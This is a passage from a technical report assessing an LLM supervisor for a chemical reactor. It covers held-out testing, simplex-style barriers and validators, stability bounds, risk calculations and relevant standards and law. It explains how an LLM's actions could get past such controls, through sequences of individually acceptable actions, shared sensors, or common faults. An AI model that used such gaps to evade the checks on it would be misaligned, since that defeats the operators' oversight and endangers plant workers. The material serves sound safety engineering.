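For a retest to be sound, the developer has to write down the suspected cause before making the fix. The dossier's developer believes that the supervisor misdiagnosed a valve fault because it had no information about the feed composition. But in a similar failure reported by Alhazmi, the same model at high effort found the true cause from the same kind of summary, so the dossier's supervisor may also have had enough information and reasoned badly.

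The developer then uses the suspected cause to predict new failures of the old version. If missing information was the problem, the old version should also misread other composition changes that affect the instruments similarly, and more reasoning effort should not help much. The developer might simulate 40 such changes. If the old version blames the valve in most of them, the developer has found a class of failures and can test whether the fix removes it.

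If the old version handles nearly all of the 40, the original failure was probably an isolated fault, like those in the 300-fault system. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 situations has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 tests, so finding one suggests that the supervisor has many others.

Next, the developer tests the new version on composition changes that weren't used to design the fix. Sixty passes with no failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate for this class at about 5%. In another set of runs, the composition changes but the trend given to the supervisor stays flat. If the added information fixed the mistake, the mistake should return. If it doesn't, the word "composition" in the prompt may have been enough to make the supervisor consider the right diagnosis, whatever the trend showed.

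The developer can use the suspected cause to predict how the fix itself could fail, and should simulate those cases too. The supervisor now depends on a composition analyser, which can drift, freeze or report late. The supervisor may also start to attribute a fault to the feed when a valve is sticking and the composition happens to be drifting harmlessly.

These targeted tests don't count towards the overall failure rate, because the developer chose them for their difficulty and not for how often they occur. Estimating that rate requires held-out scenarios, which the developer has not seen or used when building or repairing the system. Someone else should draw them from the reactor's operating profile after the developer freezes the model version, settings, prompt and validator. A simulator can generate as many as needed. The 4,440 that the dossier's developer needs would take about 41 hours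 on one machine at 33 seconds each, and cost about $10,000 at the price Alhazmi paid.

If the supervisor fails one of the held-out scenarios, the developer may study the failure and attempt another repair. The scenarios the developer has seen then join the original 300 as a quick check for side effects. The next count uses new scenarios, and the failure raises the number of passes required.

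## Limiting what the model can do, so that safety does not rest on it

The dossier's developer needs about 4,440 new passes to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and must start again after every change to the model. The developer could instead accept that the supervisor will sometimes be wrong and limit the damage it can do. If conventional equipment keeps the reactor safe whatever the supervisor proposes, the safety argument is mostly about that equipment, which engineers know how to analyse.

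### Four barriers between the model and a release

The first barrier is a limited list of actions the model can take. In the Tennessee Eastman study, the list gave the model no way to command a valve directly. The list's four prepared procedures cut production by 25% or 50% in stages, lowered the pressure, or brought the plant down to its minimum stable rate. A short list reduces the harm a mistake can do, but it may leave out the action the plant needs.

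The second barrier is the action validator. Alhazmi built one with two stages. The first checked that the action was on the list, that the new setpoint was within range and not too far from the old one, and that the model had waited long enough since its last change. The second stage simulated the next six hours with the action and without it. It rejected the action in three cases:

- The action led to a trip and doing nothing did not.
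- The action brought a trip forward by more than six minutes.
- The action reduced a pressure or temperature margin below its minimum by more than doing nothing would.

A validator can also correct a proposal. Du and Chan describe safety filters that replace a command with the nearest one that keeps the plant in a defined safe region. If the limit is 5 degrees above normal, a request for 8 becomes 5. This is faster than asking the model again, but the corrected command may not fit the rest of the model's plan.

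The third barrier is a fallback to conventional control when the model produces no acceptable action in time. The fallback also has to take over if the connection to the model's server fails. Otherwise the last setpoint stays in force, which is dangerous if conditions have changed since it was set.

The fourth barrier is the protection system, which trips the plant if the other three fail. It needs its own sensors, logic and valves, and the supervisor must not be able to change its settings.

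### The simplex architecture

Control engineers have put barriers like these around untrusted software since the 1990s, in a design called the simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories to update their software without risking a shutdown. In one anecdote, a plant never adopted a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

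In a simplex system, a complex controller runs the plant while a simple, trusted one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one brings the plant too close to danger. Sha and his colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. They invited the audience to put any bugs into the control software, but the bugs could not make the control worse.

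In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. An engineer has a slow program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she cannot verify. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does.

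Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is right. Simplex checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the plant safe after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting from that state, keeps the plant within its safety limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the plant leaves the recoverable states, so it allows for how far the plant can move between checks.

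The toy reactor from the section on proof ran away once it was more than 10 degrees too hot. If its temperature can rise by at most half a degree a minute and the module checks every two minutes, the module has to switch when the reactor is 9 degrees too hot. If the thermometer also lags by a minute, the switching point drops to 8.5 degrees.

The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller, backed by a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. In both cases, the simple controller can handle the situation in which it takes over.

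It is harder to provide a fallback for the dossier's supervisor, which acts only when the regulatory loops cannot correct a problem. Handing control back to those loops would usually end in a trip, so the only fallback that is always available is a shutdown, which is safe but stops production. On the Tennessee Eastman process, conventional advanced control kept the process running in every scenario and would make a better fallback, but an owner who has such a controller needs an LLM less.

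A simplex design made for an undamaged plant may also stop working after a physical failure, because the failure changes how the plant behaves (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, *RSimplex*). An engineer who calculates the recoverable states for a reactor with a working condenser cannot rely on them after the condenser fails.

When the design works, it largely removes the problem of model updates. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the aim as attaching the safety case to the gate rather than the model, so that the developer can replace the model without repeating the safety argument. It also warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions needed for this. A developer could lose the benefit by building a gate that doesn't check for a dangerous combination of actions because the current model never proposes it.

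### A temperature limit that holds for any setpoints

Restricting the supervisor's actions makes some proofs possible again. On the reactor, for example, the validator might keep the temperature setpoint within 5 degrees of normal. An engineer can then calculate how far the temperature can move under any sequence of setpoints in that range.

For the temperature loop analysed earlier, with r for the setpoint and y for the temperature, both measured from normal, the equations reduce to

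dy/dt = 0.4 × [r(t − 1) − y(t − 1)]

The temperature changes at 0.4 degrees a minute for each degree of error one minute earlier. Because the loop is linear, the temperature at any moment is a weighted sum of all past setpoints:

y(t) = ∫ h(τ) × r(t − τ) dτ

Here h(τ) is the weight of the setpoint τ minutes ago. If r never leaves the band, y is largest when every past setpoint was at whichever end of the band pushed the temperature the same way. This gives

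|y| ≤ 5 × ∫ |h(τ)| dτ

The weights add up to exactly 1, because the temperature eventually reaches a constant setpoint. They are positive for about the first eight minutes, then very slightly negative, with a total negative area of 0.0007. The integral of their absolute values is therefore 1.0014, so the temperature can never be more than 5.01 degrees from normal.

This limit holds for every sequence of setpoints within the band, even if the supervisor contradicts itself every minute or follows an attacker's instructions, so it requires no test of the LLM. It assumes that the reactor starts at its normal temperature, that nothing else disturbs it, and that the steam valve never fully opens or closes. The same equations show that the valve moves less than 23 percentage points either way, so the last assumption holds if the valve starts between 23% and 77% open. If other disturbances could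 move the temperature by up to 3 degrees with the setpoint fixed, the combined limit is about 8 degrees.

The proof also depends on the loop's margins. If the feed flow falls, the same steam heats less material, and the plant's gain might double. The loop would still be stable at that gain, but the integral would rise to about 1.85 and the limit to 9.2 degrees. The worst sequence jumps between the ends of the band about every 2.6 minutes, in time with the loop's oscillation. A model that answers in half a minute could produce this sequence.

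Conventional limits in the validator prevent this. If the supervisor has to wait 15 minutes between changes, the loop settles each time and the limit falls to 8.0 degrees. If each change is also capped at 1 degree, the limit falls to 5.3 degrees. An assessor should therefore ask for limits on the size and frequency of changes as well as on the range.

### The stability template

The temperature calculation is an example of a general property called input-to-state stability. A system has this property if

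|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The first term is the effect of the starting state x(0), and it fades to zero with time. The second term grows with the disturbance and is zero without one. If the reactor starts in its normal state and the setpoint changes count as the disturbance, γ multiplies their size by 1.0014.

Du and Chan's template treats the error in each LLM decision as the disturbance. It assumes that large errors are improbable and that the controller's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the error. Under these assumptions, if the loop beneath the model is input-to-state stable, the plant can deviate only by a limited amount, which depends on the size of the errors and the time between decisions.

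This is only a template, because designers have to justify the assumptions for each design. The hardest assumption to justify is the probability of a large error, since nobody knows how often an LLM will be badly wrong in a new situation. The setpoint band makes that assumption unnecessary, because if the ideal and actual setpoints are both within the band, they can't differ by more than 10 degrees.

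The template works less well for actions that switch something on. Starting a standby pump or a protective function changes the equations that describe the plant, so the effect may be large even if the developer limits the setpoints carefully. Du and Chan report that researchers have hardly analysed stability when an LLM triggers such changes. The developer can still check each permitted combination of functions separately, which is another reason to keep the list short.

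### What gets past the barriers

A temperature limit doesn't protect a vessel from overflowing. Two flow setpoints can each be within range while the inflow exceeds the outflow by 1% of the vessel's volume an hour. A half-full vessel would then fill in 50 hours. A six-hour simulation run at the start shows the level rising only from 50% to 56%, so the validator accepts the setpoints.

Later checks may not correct this. Once the vessel is within six hours of overflowing, the simulation predicts a trip whether or not the supervisor takes a new action. Then, under Alhazmi's rule, an action that leaves the trip time unchanged is no worse than doing nothing, so the validator can accept it. The supervisor still has to notice the problem and reverse it.

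This helps explain the three trips in his campaign, all caused by a vessel level going out of range. The minimum margins in his validator covered pressure and temperature but not levels. In the two GLM-5.2 failures, the model reached the trip through a series of actions that were each acceptable on their own. Alhazmi proposes checking the whole course of an episode instead of one action at a time. A simple version would limit the total change over a day, or hand control to the fallback if a level has drifted in one direction for several hours.

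The simulation inside the validator can also be wrong. Alhazmi's validator used the same forecasting tool as the language model, and that tool did not have the true disturbance as an input, so one error could affect both. A validator would be more independent if it used a different model of the plant, or fixed limits from the plant's hazard study.

A fault in shared hardware can disable several barriers at once. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that simplex guarantees nothing if an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs the safety controller and the decision module on a separate chip. Separate chips that run identical software still have the same bugs. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital control in nuclear plants has made such common faults the main concern, and the established defence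 is to use different designs.

The supervisor and the protection system also need separate sensors. If both read the same pressure transmitter and it sticks at a normal value, the supervisor may raise the pressure without the protection system tripping. The Tennessee Eastman campaign could not reveal this failure, because its simulated trips responded to the plant's true state and not to measurements.

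### Removing the validator

Alhazmi's main model passed all 39 episodes even without the validator, and again when he removed only the six-hour simulation check.

In the original run, the simulation check had rejected nothing, and the fixed limits had rejected three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions came from the model, not from the validator filtering out bad ones. The test supports that conclusion for this model and these scenarios.

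The test does not measure how much protection the validator provides, because that depends on what happens when the model proposes something dangerous. If the model does so in one episode out of 50, a 39-episode campaign has a 45% chance of containing no such proposal. A perfect validator and a useless one would then give the same result. Alhazmi also left the bounded list in place, so the test does not show what the model might have done with direct control of the valves.

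A difference was even less likely because he ran the test only on the main model, which had the fewest proposals rejected by the fixed limits. They rejected 3 of its proposals, 10 from the same model at low effort, 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 from GLM-5.2. Removing the validator from GLM-5.2, which tripped the plant twice even with the validator in place, would have been more informative.

To measure how well the validator protects the plant, a developer can bypass the LLM and send dangerous proposals directly to the validator. To find these proposals, the developer simulates the plant with the true disturbance and selects actions that cause a trip when doing nothing would not. The share that the validator blocks is its detection rate. If it blocks all of 300 proposals, and they are a fair sample of the dangerous proposals it might receive, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1%. The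 developer should also submit actions known to rescue the plant, because blocking one could cause a trip.

### Judging the action separately from the diagnosis

Checking whether the plant tripped is not enough to decide which proposals are dangerous. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each action an LLM recommends, whether or not its diagnosis is right. An action has to pass five gates, which rely on fixed rules and simulations, not on another language model. The examples in the last column are invented.

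| Gate | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The proposal is complete and matches the plant's description | It names a pump that the plant doesn't have |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and current | It relies on a flow reading already marked as faulty |
| T2 | The model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action | It raises production without recognising a loss of cooling |
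| T3 | The model's authority and the plant's procedures allow the action | It issues a direct command when it may only advise |
| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable | The extra cooling comes too late to prevent a runaway reaction |

Only actions that pass all five gates receive a score for usefulness, so a convincing explanation or a saving in production cannot make up for a safety failure. The plant's description, not the LLM, sets how far ahead T4 must simulate, so the LLM cannot keep a delayed effect out of the test by choosing a short simulation.

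The method credits appropriate caution. If the dossier's supervisor cannot tell a sticking valve from a change in the feed, asking an operator to check the valve may be the right action even though the diagnosis is incomplete. In a distillation case included with *ADMITBench*, the correct response is to refer the decision to someone with more authority. By contrast, an orderly shutdown counts as a failure in Alhazmi's pass count, even if it was the safest choice.

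*ADMITBench* could also help define what counts as mishandling a situation, which the dossier doesn't do. The developer could say that the supervisor mishandles a situation if any action it proposes fails a gate. That would make the claim testable, although someone would first have to write the rules for this reactor. Misra and colleagues have published descriptions of two plants, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, but no results for any model. They warn that a pass is not a safety certificate and that a wrong rule in the plant's description leads to a wrong verdict. The same project wrote both descriptions and the evaluator, so an independent team still has to show that the method works elsewhere.

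### What the barriers do for the dossier's numbers

With a separate protection system, a mishandled situation causes harm only if that system also fails. If the supervisor mishandles 1% of the reactor's 12 abnormal situations a year and each mistake leads to a demand on the protection system, there are 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 demands a year, nearly all of which end in a safe trip. If the protection system fails on 5 demands in 1,000, the frequency of harm is

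0.12 × 0.005 = 0.0006 a year

or about once in 1,700 years. A protection system ten times better brings this down to 0.00006 a year, or once in about 17,000 years. That would satisfy a claim of less than one release in 10,000 years, like the example in the first section.

Improving the supervisor from 1% to 0.1% would have the same calculated effect, but it is much harder to demonstrate. The stopping rule requires 4,440 new passes to support a claim of 0.1%, but only about 170 for a claim of 1%. Engineers can test a simple trip function directly, by simulating a high pressure at the sensor and checking that the valve closes. Relying less on the supervisor therefore makes the whole claim easier to support. Standards also limit the credit an owner may take for a control system.

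The calculation so far leaves out needless interventions. In the 60 quiet Tennessee Eastman episodes, one of these tripped the plant. The table shows what happens if the reactor also has 100 minor disturbances a year, as in the earlier example, and the supervisor turns some of them into demands on the protection system. It also shows the effect of a shared fault, such as a stuck transmitter, that disables the protection system in 1% of the situations the supervisor mishandles.

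| Assumption | Demands a year | Harm a year, protection fails 5 times in 1,000 | Harm a year, protection ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor mishandles 1% of 12 situations | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 |
| Also causes a demand in 1 of 1,000 minor disturbances | 0.22 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| Also causes a demand in 1 of 60 minor disturbances | 1.79 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| No needless demands, but 1% of mistakes share a fault with the protection system | 0.12 | 0.0018 | 0.0013 |

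Even one needless demand in 1,000 minor disturbances is enough to narrowly miss the target of once in 10,000 years. The rate of 1 in 60 is based on a single event, but if it is correct, harm would be fifteen times as frequent. The protection system would also face more than one demand a year, so the low-demand figures would no longer strictly apply. To show with 95% confidence that needless interventions add no more than the 0.12 demands already counted, the developer would need about 2,500 simulated minor disturbances without a trip, and the dossier contains none.

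The shared fault matters most when the protection system is good. Making that system ten times better reduces harm tenfold in the first three rows but by less than a third in the last, because the improvement does not help when both layers fail together. A developer who wants credit for an excellent protection system therefore has to trace every sensor, cable, power supply and network connection that the system shares with the supervisor.

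The supervisor's failure rate still matters. If it mishandled every abnormal situation, the protection system would face 12 demands a year, a hundred times as many as in the first row. With the barriers in place, the developer can make a weaker claim about the LLM, but must still support it with evidence from held-out scenarios, including uneventful ones in which the right action is to do nothing.

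## What current rules and standards demand

An owner who wants to install the dossier's supervisor has to satisfy the law and, in practice, the engineering standards that inspectors use as benchmarks. As of late 2026, the EU, Britain, the United States and Canada seem to have no binding rule written specifically for LLMs on process plants, but general duties on employers and on operators of hazardous sites already apply. The EU's AI Act is also binding, though its main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. The most direct advice on LLMs comes from government cybersecurity agencies and has no legal force.

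### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on integrating AI into operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. Partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand helped write it.

The agencies warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions by itself, and that it can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their overview of typical uses places LLMs in a company's business networks, well above the controllers in the network hierarchy, working on data exported from the plant.

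Whether this advice rules out the dossier's supervisor depends on what counts as a safety decision. The developer could argue that the protection system makes those decisions and the supervisor only keeps the plant running. That argument works only if the developer takes no safety credit for the supervisor, because claiming that the supervisor prevents accidents means that an LLM is making safety decisions.

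The agencies encourage owners to try explanation tools but say it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for OT. The theorems and experiments described earlier are good reasons for that doubt.

They recommend testing in stages, starting with quick, simplified tests and moving on to realistic tests that include actual control hardware. Only then should the system be tested in the working plant. The dossier contains only software simulations, so it covers only the early part of this sequence.

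Owners should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the switch. The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. They add that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

Another recommendation is to compare false positives with the number of real events. At a reactor with 100 minor disturbances and 12 real upsets a year, a supervisor that intervened needlessly as often as the models in the Tennessee Eastman campaign did would do so about 70 times a year, or nearly six times for every real upset.

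Some of the advice is difficult for any LLM supervisor to follow. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems permanent access to that network, but a model on a supplier's server has to send setpoints back in. The agencies also ask owners to consider established technology first. Since conventional advanced control did at least as well as the LLMs in the Tennessee Eastman campaign, a developer should be ready to explain what the LLM adds.

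### The limit on credit for an ordinary control system

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, separates the protection system from the basic process control system, which runs the plant day to day. The dossier's supervisor belongs with the control system because it works by changing that system's setpoints and its developer did not build it to the standard.

The standard lets an owner assume that an ordinary control system reduces the frequency of an accident by at most a factor of 10. In effect, the owner has to assume that the system fails in at least 1 in 10 of the situations it should handle. The owner also may not assume that failures of the control system itself create dangerous situations less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. These limits come from the 2016 edition, and an assessor should confirm them in IEC's *Functional safety* (2026),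 a collection of all the standard's parts dated June 2026.

The dossier's claimed failure rate for the model is 1 in 1,000 situations, but under IEC 61511 the owner may assume no better than 1 in 10 for an ordinary control system. At 12 abnormal situations a year, that leaves 1.2 demands a year on the protection system. If the protection system fails in 5 of 1,000 demands, harm follows about once in 170 years. The previous section's figure of once in 1,700 years assumed that the model fails in 1% of situations, a lower rate than the standard allows the owner to assume. To keep harm below once in 10,000 years, the owner would need a protection system that fails less than once in 12,000 demands, or other independent layers of protection such as relief valves. These figures are only approximate, because the calculation is meant for protection systems that face no more than one demand a year.

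The limit also greatly reduces the amount of testing the developer needs. With one failure on record, the stopping rule described earlier requires about 46 upsets in total to support a failure rate of 1 in 10 with 95% confidence. The dossier already has 300. If those upsets are a fair sample and the simulator is accurate, they are enough to support the strongest claim the standard allows, but far too few to support the developer's own claim.

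Even the factor of 10 requires the supervisor to be independent of whatever started the upset. If a stuck transmitter causes the upset and the supervisor reads the same transmitter, the owner cannot count the supervisor as a separate layer. For each upset, the developer would have to identify the sensors, valves and computers that the supervisor needs.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

The limits in IEC 61511 apply whatever technology the control system uses. The main international document on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged.

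The report sorts AI by how a plant uses it. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | An LLM decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | An LLM looks for faults in the protection system's sensors |
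| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An LLM writes the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An LLM checks the design documents |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An LLM supervisor changes how often the protection system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An LLM writes shift reports from exported data |

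It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, they can identify extra methods that make up for what those standards lack. For class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough.

According to TR 5469, the software libraries under a neural network can be class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be class II or III. An LLM supervisor is probably class III today because it is hard to specify and verify, as described earlier. TR 5469 finds no adequate way to reduce the risk of class III technology at usage levels A1 to C, but at level D ordinary safety engineering is enough for any class.

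A developer therefore has a strong incentive to argue for level D. But the report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and the dossier's supervisor does that. The developer could get closer to level D by claiming no credit for the supervisor and proving that nothing it does can cause a reactor trip. The temperature limit in the previous section is one part of such a proof, which would also have to cover pressure, vessel levels and every function that the supervisor can switch on. It is uncertain whether an assessor would then accept level D.

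TR 5469 warns that a system can explain its decision clearly and coherently, yet inaccurately or incompletely. The report suggests asking whether there is enough information, whether the intended reader can understand it, whether it is consistently correct, complete and reproducible, and whether it is adequate for the confidence required. The dossier's two explanations are easy to understand, but the developer has not repeated them or tested them with a replay. The report also says that explanations can be useful after an accident, provided that someone recorded the inputs.

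The report also gives a reason for caution about human oversight. In its example, a self-driving car slows down on black ice, and the driver, who cannot see the ice, takes over because the slowdown seems unnecessary. A control-room operator could override a correct production cut for the same reason.

The report also identifies vague specifications as a problem, because even a tolerable level of safety is hard to define without a clear account of what the system should do. The dossier, for example, does not define "mishandles". At levels A1 to C, the classification also allows learning only during development, so a supervisor that kept training itself on the plant's data would fall outside it.

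### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds. A catalogue entry from IEC (2026) lists the third edition of Part 1 as still in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the 2010 edition remains current.

That edition barely mentions AI. Its software part rates one use, AI for correcting faults, as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. IEC (2010) also requires any organisation that modifies safety-related software to analyse the effects of the change and then recheck the affected modules, or the whole system at the higher SILs. An LLM has no such separate modules, so an assessor should treat a new prompt or a fine-tuned model as a change to the whole system.

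The new edition deals with AI mainly by referring to other documents. The voting draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies to class I technology. It applies to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a set of specifications still in preparation. It does not cover class III software, which probably includes LLMs.

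The scope of the draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. The version published by BSI, the British standards body, lists classes II and III after class I in a garbled sentence that a reader could take to include all three. The final text will need to clarify this.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is not ready to fill the gap. Its third part, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026. Even when finished, TS 22440 would help the dossier's developer only by showing that an LLM supervisor can be class II.

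The draft of Part 1 also allows a SIL for the hardware that runs an AI model of any class, including class III. A vendor could therefore mislead buyers by truthfully advertising an LLM on "SIL 3 hardware", even with no evidence about the model's decisions.

The standard and the dossier treat software failures differently. In the standard, a systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, that only a change to the design, manufacture or procedures can remove. According to the draft, nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of such failures. A developer meets the target failure rate for a safety function by following all the standard's requirements on design, checking and management. A count of passed tests can help show that the target is met, but it cannot replace following those requirements. LLMs fit this scheme badly because some of their failures depend on random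 sampling.

The draft suggests a safety case as one way to show compliance. It also introduces minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a system. In the dossier, the developer did all the checking.

### When the EU AI Act applies

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. An LLM in a plant can become high-risk in two ways, and both depend on whether it is a safety component. The Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

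First, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text describes such components as protecting the infrastructure or people without being necessary for the infrastructure to work, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An LLM that protects a district-heating boiler could qualify, but the listed infrastructure does not include reactors that make solvents, even dangerous ones.

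The other way a system can be high-risk is through product law. The Act lists EU laws on machinery, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres and other products. An AI safety component of such a product is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The dossier's supervisor might fall outside this category too, because the protection system performs the safety functions. But the definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers people, which could include the supervisor if its mistakes lead to demands on the protection system. The developer should get a legal opinion before relying on an exemption.

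If the supervisor is high-risk, its provider has to do the following, among other things:

- **Testing:** Test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance.
- **Accuracy:** Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions.
- **Transparency:** Give users enough information to interpret the output, including the system's limitations.
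- **Oversight:** Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it.
- **Records:** Make the system log events automatically.

The Act does not set a failure rate or require any particular method of explanation. Providers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only if it has that ability. A feature attribution could help an operator interpret a command, but it could not make up for missing tests. The Act separately creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but that right does not cover the critical infrastructure category.

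Providers in that category can also assess their own systems without an outside body, so an owner who wants an independent check would have to arrange it by contract.

A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. A change is substantial if it happens after the system goes on sale or into service, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The dossier's new composition trend came before installation, so it is part of the design. An unplanned update to the model two years later could be a substantial modification. If the plant's owner or an integrator makes such a change, that company takes on the provider's duties.

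The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the critical infrastructure category and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act generally exempts systems already in use before the relevant date until someone significantly changes their design, so a developer who installs a supervisor early could avoid these duties for years.

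In the meantime, the EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of chemical sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to review their safety arrangements before any modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. This applies whether or not the AI Act classifies the supervisor as high-risk.

### Self-evolving safety components in machinery

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and for machines with such systems built in.

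The dossier's supervisor probably falls outside this rule, because a separate protection system ensures the safety functions. A vessel with no moving parts isn't machinery in any case, although a stirrer or a packaging line is. The rule could apply if a developer used an LLM to decide when to stop a stirrer for safety reasons. The Regulation's definitions don't settle whether a model whose parameters stay fixed after sale is self-evolving, so the developer should ask the assessment body early.

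Under the Regulation, self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy must also not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The limited action list from the previous section would help meet this requirement. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions.

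The Omnibus negotiations also dealt with the overlap between machinery law and the AI Act. A manufacturer should check the amended texts to see which duties apply to its product.

### Workplace and major-hazard law

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces it, expects employers to assess and control the risks of any AI that affects health and safety. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

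IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a professional body for engineers, explains that a developer normally demonstrates safety by following established standards. AI methods differ too much from those recommended in conventional safety standards for this to be enough, so the developer has to fill the gap with other safety arguments. Where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large, the IET recommends a precautionary approach. The dossier currently does not demonstrate compliance with a standard or include an alternative safety argument.

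A legal article in National Law Review reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes, and that employers cannot pass their legal duties to a vendor or an algorithm. The article advises keeping people in charge of decisions to stop or restart work. It deals mainly with AI that monitors workers and machines, but the employer's responsibility is the same when a language model supervises equipment.

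OSHA's older rule on process safety management is more specific. It covers sites with large quantities of listed hazardous chemicals or flammable substances. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must document the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and tell the affected workers. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification, such as a new pump of the same design. A new version of an LLM can hardly qualify, because no specification describes how the old version behaved. An employer who lets a supplier update the model without notice could therefore violate the rule unknowingly.

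The same rule requires written procedures that include the steps for correcting deviations from normal operation. A supervisor that chooses among prepared procedures, like the four in the Tennessee Eastman study, fits this requirement reasonably well. A supervisor that devises a new sequence of setpoints during an upset fits it only if the written procedures define the limits within which it may do so.

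### What nuclear regulators have published

Nuclear rules don't apply to the dossier's chemical reactor, but they show what a stricter regulator would ask for. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear use. It offers principles and creates no new requirements. The regulators say the scrutiny a system needs depends on how autonomous it is and what would happen if it failed. They advise developers to consider how the surrounding system would contain an AI failure, and to manage the AI throughout its life.

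Existing rules demand more than explanations and simulation tests. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two kinds of evidence for software that is important to safety. The developer has to show that it built the software well, and a separate team has to check the finished product. A company that rents an LLM would struggle to show that the model was built well, because it knows little about how the supplier trained it. The independent check could include statistical tests on held-out scenarios.

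The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI has a scale of autonomy that runs from AI that helps people decide, through AI that decides under human supervision, to AI that decides without it. The dossier's supervisor would be near the top of this scale. On existing US power reactors, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, and anyone who operates other equipment that may affect the reactor's power needs a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. These rules leave little room for an LLM that acts alone. Changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of certain accidents or malfunctions also need approval in advance. The commission has been revising many of its rules under a 2025 executive order, so an applicant should check the current text.

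In Canada, a nuclear operator needs written approval from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission for a change that goes beyond the basis of its licence. An operator in any of the three countries would struggle to justify a model that its supplier can change without notice.

### The dossier against each text

| Text | Status | Would the dossier satisfy it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC | Advice | No | Tests with control hardware, a tested fallback with thresholds, a human role, a count of needless interventions |
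| IEC 61511 | Voluntary standard, used as a benchmark | Not for 1 in 1,000; possibly for 1 in 10 | Proof that the supervisor is independent of the cause of each upset, and a representative sample of upsets |
| TR 5469 | Technical report without requirements | No, if the supervisor is class III at level C | A definition of "mishandles", checked explanations, and either methods that justify class II or separation that justifies level D |
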